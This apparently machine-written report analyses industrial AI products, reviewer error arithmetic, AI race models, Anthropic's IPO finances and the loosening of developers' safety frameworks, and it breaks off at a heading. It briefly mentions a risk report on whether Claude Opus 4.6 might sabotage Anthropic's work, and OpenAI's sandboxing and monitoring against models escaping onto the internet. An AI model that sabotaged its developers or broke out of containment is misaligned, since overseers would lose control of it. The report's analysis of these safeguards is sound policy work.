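The standard works with any developer's model, and Anthropic intends to make it open source. Anthropic's usage policy requires that people be able to monitor and stop dangerous autonomous equipment, but the policy applies only to users of Claude. Once the standard is open source, a factory could connect a rival's model to the same robot arm, and Anthropic's policy would no longer cover the arm.

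Outside observers have raised questions about permissions, monitoring and security, as in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026). Anthropic says it will use the preview to build more safety evaluations with its partners, and will publish its findings when it opens the standard. This means partners have been running machines while Anthropic is still working out how to test whether that is safe. This seems reasonable with a small group of expert laboratories, since somebody has to find out what goes wrong. It would be less reasonable if Anthropic responded to a competitor's launch by opening the standard before the evaluations were ready, but there is no evidence of that so far.

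### Advice in the factory and the control room

People still choose the production plan at Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, which the company advertises as a blueprint for "autonomous manufacturing". In October 2026 Siemens described an AI agent it had developed with Nvidia for the factory, where about 1,000 people make power electronics and automation equipment. When new orders arrive, the agent generates several production plans and shows planners how each would affect the measures they care about. Siemens tests a plan on a digital twin, a software simulation of the whole factory, before anyone puts it into practice.

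The twin is a second check that doesn't rely on a planner's attention. It could reveal that a plan needs two products on the same line at once, but it is less likely to catch an error it shares with the agent. If both use a record that shows 400 housings in stock when there are 40, the plan will work in simulation, but production will stop when the factory runs out of housings.

Siemens says that this kind of planning can cut costs by up to 20%. It names its own technology and Nvidia's, but doesn't identify the language model behind the agent, so it's unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is involved. Much of the factory's AI may not involve a language model. The factory already uses more than 100 AI algorithms in production, logistics, quality inspection and maintenance.

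Honeywell's control-room assistant also makes recommendations, but they bear more directly on a dangerous process. It warns operators an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm, which gives them time to act but little time to check the prediction. A planner at Erlangen can presumably spend an hour checking a doubtful plan and lose only that hour. So two products at the same level of involvement can leave very different amounts of time for human judgement.

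The table gives the highest level of involvement that the companies have described for each product. It includes Resolve, the repair assistant that IFS built on Claude, but leaves out Hitachi's HMAX, which is a suite of products at various levels.

| Product | Highest level described | What the AI can change directly | Frontier developer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Manufacturing | Recommends | Drafts of quotes, reports and requests | Yes, Claude |
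| Resolve (IFS) | Recommends | Nothing on the equipment; a person does the repair | Yes, Claude |
| Infor Industry AI for Claude | Acts after a person approves | Purchase orders, stock and production records | Yes, Claude |
| Model Hardware Standard (research preview) | Acts alone | Settings and movements of connected devices | Any model can use it; Anthropic has tested Claude |
| Planning agent at Erlangen (Siemens and Nvidia) | Recommends | Production plans, which planners then choose between | Not disclosed |
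| Control-room assistant (Honeywell) | Recommends | Nothing described; operators act on its predictions | Not disclosed |

The products known to use a frontier developer's model commercially thus do not operate machines themselves. One product does, but it is a preview used mostly in laboratories. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but the arrangement may not last, because customers pay for completed work and every approval takes up someone's time.

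### How an error reaches a machine

A model with no direct control over a machine can still cause damage if someone follows its wrong advice. According to Anthropic, Resolve assists engineers on transmission poles and in engine rooms. Suppose a technician films a shaking fan, and the model's diagnosis is a loose mounting when the real fault is a cracked blade. The technician tightens the bolts, the shaking eases for a while, and the blade breaks a week later. A human was formally in control throughout, because the technician made the repair. This kind of accident becomes more likely as the model improves, because people tend to stop double-checking a source that has been right many times in a row.

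Errors can also spread through records, where they are harder to trace. An assistant that writes up a maintenance visit might record that a technician replaced a safety valve when he only inspected it. The scheduling software would then postpone the next inspection for two years without anyone having decided to delay it. Infor's plugin could cause a similar problem through purchasing if a planner approved an order for bolts of a weaker grade that looked almost identical on the screen. An office system can therefore affect physical safety without any connection to the equipment, so the assurance that it doesn't operate machinery is accurate but incomplete.

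The last way these products can control equipment is through the code they write. Many machines follow a program in a small industrial computer that repeats the same instructions several times a second. If an engineer asks a language model to write that program, the model is not involved when the machine runs, and no one approves the individual movements. A mistake in the order of two steps, such as starting a pump before its outlet valve has opened, will recur until somebody finds it. Testing on a simulator can catch such mistakes before the program reaches the plant, but it works best for situations the engineers thought to simulate.

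### How often are the models wrong?

A plant manager deciding how much checking to pay for would want to know the error rate, but the companies mostly publish other figures. IFS and Siemens report time and money saved. Honeywell's figure of five to ten minutes is how far ahead its assistant predicts alarms. It doesn't measure how many alarms the assistant missed or how many false ones it predicted.

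QuEra, a quantum computer company that took part in Anthropic's preview, gave an AI agent control over parts of its laser system. The company's machines need lasers held at a very precise frequency, and occasionally a laser drifts off and has to be brought back. The agent developed a controller that recovers the frequency without human help 99.3% of the time.

This is an impressive result for a narrow task, but it's probably weak evidence about repairs in a factory. An instrument can measure whether a laser is at the right frequency, so the agent could try things until they worked. A technician with a rattling pipe may not learn for months whether the diagnosis was correct. Anthropic also chose which early projects to publish, and it doesn't report how many attempts the figure is based on or how often a controller written by an engineer would have succeeded.

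Anthropic published a less flattering example from the biotechnology company Genentech, whose researchers used the standard to automate a common test of how much protein a sample contains. The test requires a robot arm, a machine that dispenses liquids and another that reads the results. Some samples foamed and caused errors, and the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise these as physical failures, not software bugs. Anthropic explains that Claude has learned about the physical world through text and images, and that its physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

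This mistake matters because it would be easy to make in a plant. A model that mistakes a half-blocked pipe for a software problem might rewrite a working program to push harder. The readings would return to normal, but the pressure would go up. At Genentech, experts in the room knew what foam does. A customer that buys an AI assistant because its experienced engineers have retired is in a worse position because it has fewer such experts.

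### What happens when review weakens

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the reviewer. All the figures here are illustrative and do not come from any real product.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Reviewers would then stop 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, and two would reach the plant. In general, the number of errors that reach the plant is the number of recommendations times the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss.

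| Illustrative case | Recommendations a month | Wrong | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| Hurried review | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better model, relaxed reviewers | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Five times the work, same reviewers | 5,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| No review (the model acts alone) | 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 20 |

In the case of the better model, the developer has halved the error rate from 2% to 1%, but more errors reach the plant than before because reviewers who seldom see a mistake have stopped looking hard for one. This happens whenever reviewers catch less than 80% of the new model's errors. A developer could truthfully advertise the lower error rate while its customer's safety record got worse.

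When a customer extends a successful pilot to the whole company without hiring more reviewers, the volume of work grows and reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. In the table, these two changes raise the number of uncaught errors from two to 40 a month, even though the model is the same.

The calculation is too optimistic because it treats all errors as equally easy to catch. Reviewers will spot a recommendation to fit an obviously wrong part, but the mistakes they miss are the plausible ones, and a language model is good at sounding plausible. Some errors also do more harm than others, so two a month may be tolerable for spare parts but not for relief valves.

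A plant can measure what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by adding deliberate mistakes to their queue, in a test where approvals have no effect, and counting how many they stop. Repeating the test every few months will also show whether the reviewers are getting less careful.

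## Why might competition weaken caution, and why might it not?

Testing an AI model before release and fixing the problems found takes time, and rivals can use that time to win customers with newer products. This gives developers a reason to be less careful. But competition also punishes carelessness, because a manufacturer that loses a week's production to a model's bad recommendation can buy its next model from another developer.

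### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled mathematically how a race could push developers into risks that none of them would take alone. In their model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

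A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

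In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and the team gains e if it is the builder. So the benefit of cutting the corner is ε × se/µ. The cost arises if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, because its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the benefit equals the cost:

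se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en. Otherwise, the teams choose complete safety and the probability is zero.

When µ = 1 and two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it rises to 80%. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

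Knowledge also tends to make the race more dangerous. The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
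| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, a team that knows it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes fewer precautions. When everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to drop enough precautions to make competing not worthwhile for the runner-up. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is how much teams mind a rival winning, so a narrow lead means little safety. Real developers are probably closest to this second case, since anyone can buy access to a rival's AI model and test it. Amodei estimates that their leads are only a few months.

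### Industrial buyers don't pick one winner

Industrial buyers such as Hitachi use several developers at once, so a developer that comes second for a task doesn't lose everything. The race model could represent this with a lower e. With three teams and µ = 1, its simplest formula gives complete safety when e is a third or less.

That result is too optimistic, because it assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster. If a developer's AI misdiagnoses a vibrating fan at a plant, the developer loses some reputation and perhaps a customer, but the plant suffers most of the damage. The developer therefore has less reason to be careful than a team in the race model.

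Competition for customers also has no fixed end. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, point out that AI development may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead. A company in such a race still has reason to hurry if several rivals are close behind, but less reason if coming first is worth little. They note that later entrants can often copy the leader's research and see what the market wants.

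When industrial buyers keep their AI models replaceable, a developer that releases a model late can still win their work, so it loses less by waiting. But a developer whose model falls behind can quickly lose work to a rival, which is a reason not to wait.

Sales to industry also help to pay for a different race, to build the most capable AI of all, where the idea of a single winner is more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. (He is the blogger thezvi.)

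*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that slowed all three, the same progress would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at that speed.

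Gan leaves income from serving customers out of what the developers compete for, so the numbers don't measure the effect of competition for industrial customers. Gan's comparison of different kinds of promise is more useful. If every developer spent 25% of its computing power on safety research, five times the baseline, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. A developer that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule would, because its rivals would slow down only partly. So if Gan is right, promises about pace could reduce the danger most, but only if developers make them together.

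### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people, rather than actual developers, in a simplified race. Participants played in pairs and in each round chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

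The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played between the 60% and 90% maximum-risk groups, though they had predicted safer play when the maximum risk was higher. They also found that a person's general taste for risk did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, though they had expected it to.

In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. People who were behind also tended to choose it more often than people who were ahead. This second pattern is fragile, because the effect of position after two Safe choices was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

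These patterns emerged after the planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on them. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show whether people would take fewer risks without one. A setback in the experiment hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas a developer's risks can harm other people.

### When markets reward caution

Drug companies race to be first too, but they don't compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries have to pay for their safety failures. Regulators can penalise them, injured people can sue, and customers can go elsewhere. If these costs are large enough, a company that rushes out a dangerous product loses money even if it is first.

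Customers can exert this pressure only if both they and the company selling the product know how safe it is. Askell and colleagues doubted that either would know enough about AI. Buyers can't judge the safety of a complex neural network by inspecting it, and even its makers struggle to predict when it will fail.

Industrial firms are better placed than most buyers to evaluate AI models because they employ engineers, buy repeatedly, and can test a model on old faults whose cause they know. But such tests often miss rare errors. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 recommendations, a test of 500 cases will find no dangerous advice about 95% of the time.

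*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain like the one that runs through IFS, in which one developer sells access to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, and both they and the developer can pay to make the model safer. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because a firm with a safer model has lower costs and gains partly by taking sales from its competitors.

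A developer may spend too little on safety because it has to bargain over its fees and can't collect the full value of a safer model. Suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save its customers $15 million, but the developer could raise its fees by only half of that saving. The developer would lose $2.5 million by doing the training, even though it and its customers together would be $5 million better off.

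Tsoy's result suggests that competition among suppliers such as IFS may favour safety. It doesn't show whether rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI does too, because the main analysis has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risks. Spending more on safety than is most profitable may still be less than the public would want.

### Harm to the customer and harm to everyone else

If an AI model misdiagnoses a fault at a distillery, the distillery loses production, so it will pay for a more reliable model, up to the value of the losses it expects to avoid. This incentive fails to account for harm to people other than the buyer. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A car with bad brakes can also hit a pedestrian, who had no say in which car the driver bought.

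Suppose a safeguard costs an electricity company £1 million a year. It would save the company £600,000 in lost sales and repairs, and save the people it supplies £3 million in damage from blackouts. The company won't buy the safeguard, even though the total benefit is £3.6 million. If the law makes the company compensate people for half of their losses, its own saving rises to £2.1 million and the safeguard becomes worth buying. Whether an industrial customer rewards caution can therefore depend on the law it operates under as much as on its own preferences.

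Some harms don't affect the buyer. A developer might restrict an AI model that finds security flaws so that criminals can't use it to attack a waterworks. A biscuit factory that uses the same model gains almost nothing from this restriction, and its security staff may find it a nuisance. If a rival sells a similar model without the restriction, the more careful developer is at a disadvantage in competing for the factory's business.

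Liability also works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Customers are therefore more likely to reward a developer for reading gauges more accurately than for limiting dangerous capabilities. For dangers that customers don't pay to avoid, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

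### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, indicates how much money is at stake. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The company took in more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The first quarter's revenue in the table comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. The later figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the amended filing of 2 November. The first quarter's operating result is the half-year loss minus the second quarter's profit.

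| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Average per week | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | $0.36 billion | Loss of about $1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | $0.89 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | $1.30 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

The third-quarter figure replaces the $16.8 billion that Anthropic gave prospective investors in October (Business Standard, *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*). Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'.

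No Anthropic customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the nine months to September, but the five largest together accounted for about 25%. The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, make up about a fifth, which is possible only if both are very close to 10%. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Most pay only for what they use. These figures don't separate industrial firms from banks or software companies, so the share of revenue from factories and utilities is unknown.

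Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure to grow. According to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026), the company has commitments of about $895 billion and expects to incur half of that before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. It had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, but these can't cover the difference for long, so it would need to grow to meet its commitments even if no rival released anything new.

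Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who accept fewer limits, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The warning shows that the company recognises a conflict between caution and competition. It is weak evidence that the conflict has changed what Anthropic does, because companies routinely list many risks in a prospectus.

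In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns about the risks of too little caution. It acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that AI that causes catastrophic harm could expose it to liability and damage its reputation. It also warns that customers could delay purchases or not buy at all because of the dispute over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In that case, caution would cost Anthropic sales without slowing its research.

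Since 19 November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. They can't easily force the company to hurry, because the seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But its employees have also received shares, so a falling share price would affect the people who decide when a model is ready.

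### What would a week's delay cost?

Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter". In an article about a filing in late October, this most naturally means July to September. But the original filing contained full accounts only up to June, so the figure may be for April to June.

If the figure describes July to September, Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week, including about $1 billion from recent models. For April to June, the amounts are $0.9 billion and $0.7 billion. Delaying the next model would put this revenue at risk, but Anthropic would probably lose much less, because most customers would keep paying for the current model while they waited.

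A rough estimate of the loss assumes that a week's delay pushes all of Anthropic's growth back by a week. Revenue that grows 47% in a quarter grows about 3% a week, so each later week would bring in about 3% less than it otherwise would have. That is roughly $40 million a week at the third-quarter rate, or about half a billion dollars over a quarter. The estimate may be too high because some growth doesn't depend on new models, or too low because some customers would move to a rival and stay there.

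The 80% figure also overstates how much customers care about having the latest model. If a developer replaces its models every few months and customers switch each time, almost all of its revenue will come from recent models, even if many customers would have been content with the old ones. Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, so they don't seem eager to leave. And the company has put off training a powerful model at least once over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

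### OpenAI's revenue and the fall in prices

OpenAI is still privately owned, so most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from leaks. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that in October 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion to investors and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. The $50 billion figure would be just under $1 billion a week, compared with Anthropic's $1.3 billion. The comparison is loose, because annualised revenue is usually a recent month multiplied by 12, while Anthropic's figure comes from a full quarter's accounts.

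OpenAI also seems to earn more when it releases a new model. According to a press report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its annualised revenue was over $40 billion, up 35% in the quarter to date, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI told investors that growth accelerated again after it launched Astra. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter but was still 47%, so the two companies may mostly have been winning new business rather than each other's customers.

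Competition has also lowered prices. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. OpenAI told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use, and that it might cut prices again.

Lower prices don't necessarily lead to less testing. A developer pays for a model's pre-release tests once, no matter how many customers use it, so it can still afford them if a price cut brings in enough extra business. But safeguards that run on every request, such as software that screens a model's answers, cost more as use grows. A developer whose profit on each request is shrinking will be more tempted to trim these safeguards.

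Some of the price pressure comes from open models, which customers can download and run themselves. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so evidently many customers consider its models worth paying for.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a developer that held back a dangerous model for four months would lose sales, and by the end of that time anyone could download an open model about as capable.

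## Have developers loosened their written commitments because of rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made commitments in their safety frameworks depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its pledge to pause with a promise to delay that depends on how far ahead it is and how careful its competitors are.

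### What Anthropic used to promise

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It named dangerous capabilities in advance, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and set out the protections each would require. These protections came in numbered levels. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) included security against theft by non-state attackers, and ASL-4 would add security against theft by states.

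If Anthropic couldn't immediately give a model the ASL-3 protections it needed, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If several measures were equally safe, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. If none was good enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

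The pledge had an exception, set out in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI posed overall, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

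### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to promote the industry recommendations by example and lobbying, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the old and new texts for three capabilities. The definitions of the second and third changed slightly between versions.

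| Dangerous capability | Version 2.2: protection required | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
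| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | Protections as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses; proposals to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and a report that outsiders review | A strong argument that covers states, company insiders and the models themselves |

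Anthropic kept its existing protections but stopped promising ones it had not yet built. The safeguards on Claude may have looked the same in the week of the change. The loosening affects more dangerous future models, for which the protections would be much more expensive.

The new version also adds requirements. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it calls these goals public aims, not hard commitments. It says a published roadmap helps protect work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Outsiders must also review its risk reports for some models, and they may publish their disagreements.

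Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company can do that anyway, so the change doesn't restore the pledge. Version 3.2 was more substantial, because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

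### When Anthropic would still delay

That appendix contains what remains of the pledge to pause, which covers "highly capable" models. Anthropic provisionally defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It promises to delay such a model in two situations.

Anthropic will wait in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

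The appendix contains no promise to delay in the case that seems most likely, where several developers are close together and at least one isn't demonstrably careful. One such developer is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five meet it is about 33%.

Anthropic also changed what it must do when it is unsure. Under the old policy, if it couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Under the appendix, it must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

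### Did rivals cause Anthropic's change?

Anthropic said it changed its policy because it feared that less careful competitors would set the pace if it stopped alone. GovAI reports another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A policy that rewards a company for underestimating danger is bad, and would be worth changing even without rivals. But Anthropic could have fixed this in other ways, such as letting an outside body decide when a model had reached a threshold.

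The timing suggests that the old promise was about to become harder to keep. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage Anthropic's work. The company had concluded that the model hadn't reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. But it conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. The next threshold up required security against states.

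The approaching threshold and the rivals probably mattered together, because a pause hurts a developer far more if its rivals carry on. A monopolist could have met the same threshold by taking another year.

Critics of the rewrite object that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on other companies, it could have written that from the start. They seem right. The old footnote partly answers them because it did mention rivals, but only as an exception for use once a rival had behaved dangerously or was about to. Version 3.0 made the dependence on rivals the normal rule when, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

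Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had attached a similar condition a year earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google depends less on selling AI than Anthropic does, so this is some evidence that Anthropic's need for revenue wasn't the main cause. Both texts would also be explained by one company copying the other, or by a worry common to all the leading developers that one company's caution achieves little if the others press on.

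Companies may also loosen a commitment because it is awkward to keep, and Anthropic has loosened its policy for reasons with no obvious connection to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late, and explained that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, because it judged that they added little to the risk.

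Competition to build powerful AI was probably a cause of the February change, though not the only one. Neither the explanations nor the timing is evidence that competition for industrial customers contributed.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI put its exception, which lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's release, in the main text. Its April 2025 announcement of the revised Preparedness Framework listed four conditions for such an adjustment. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

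These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote in some ways. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Anthropic also didn't promise to stay more careful than the rival. But OpenAI didn't promise to push for regulation, and it decides for itself whether it has met its conditions.

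Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. That timing is consistent with commercial haste, but the clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards later and doesn't itself shorten reviews. OpenAI could also keep the clause without ever using it.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. Its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), contains no new wording and neither repeats nor withdraws the clause about rivals, so it is unclear whether the clause will remain.

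The changes OpenAI did describe in August all make its rules stricter. It now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, so that a model can't break out onto the internet. It also requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models have access to tools during testing or trial-and-error training. If the monitoring detects a likely serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

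OpenAI made these changes after the Hugging Face breach, when it faced no less competition than before. Competition evidently doesn't prevent a developer from making large sacrifices after a serious incident.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what rivals' available models already create. The argument for OpenAI's clause is that safeguards achieve little if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, but the developer that uses them still loses customers.

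An invented example shows both the appeal of the argument and the problem with it. Suppose criminals do £100 million of damage a year if one developer sells an unprotected model, and each further unprotected model adds £5 million. If a rival's model is already unprotected, a developer would prevent only £5 million of damage a year by protecting its own, and might reasonably conclude that this isn't worth the cost.

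If five developers all reason this way, the damage is £120 million. Each can truthfully claim that protecting its own model would reduce this by only £5 million. These five reductions add up to £25 million, leaving £95 million that no developer accounts for. The developers could prevent all the damage, but only if all five protected their models.

OpenAI's conditions don't fully solve this problem. Each of the five could find that its own adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, because each would compare the extra £5 million with the damage already happening. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is more useful, since it prevents OpenAI from weakening its safeguards to match the rival's. But the least careful developer would still influence everyone else's safeguards, which is much like the outcome Anthropic says it fears from pausing alone.

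Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 assigns the highest level of risk to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. Meta's model does not meet this definition if a rival's model can already do the same. A careless release by another developer could therefore lower the classification of Meta's model without Meta having to announce an exception.

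The argument is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is weaker when a rival sells access through its own servers, because the rival could quickly add safeguards, or a government could require them. Anthropic's old promise to lobby for regulation at least reflected the fact that a common rule could change every developer's behaviour at once.

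Marginal risk is also irrelevant to many industrial accidents. If Claude misreads a pressure gauge, the damage is just as great even if GPT would have made the same mistake.

### OpenAI's former ban on running critical infrastructure

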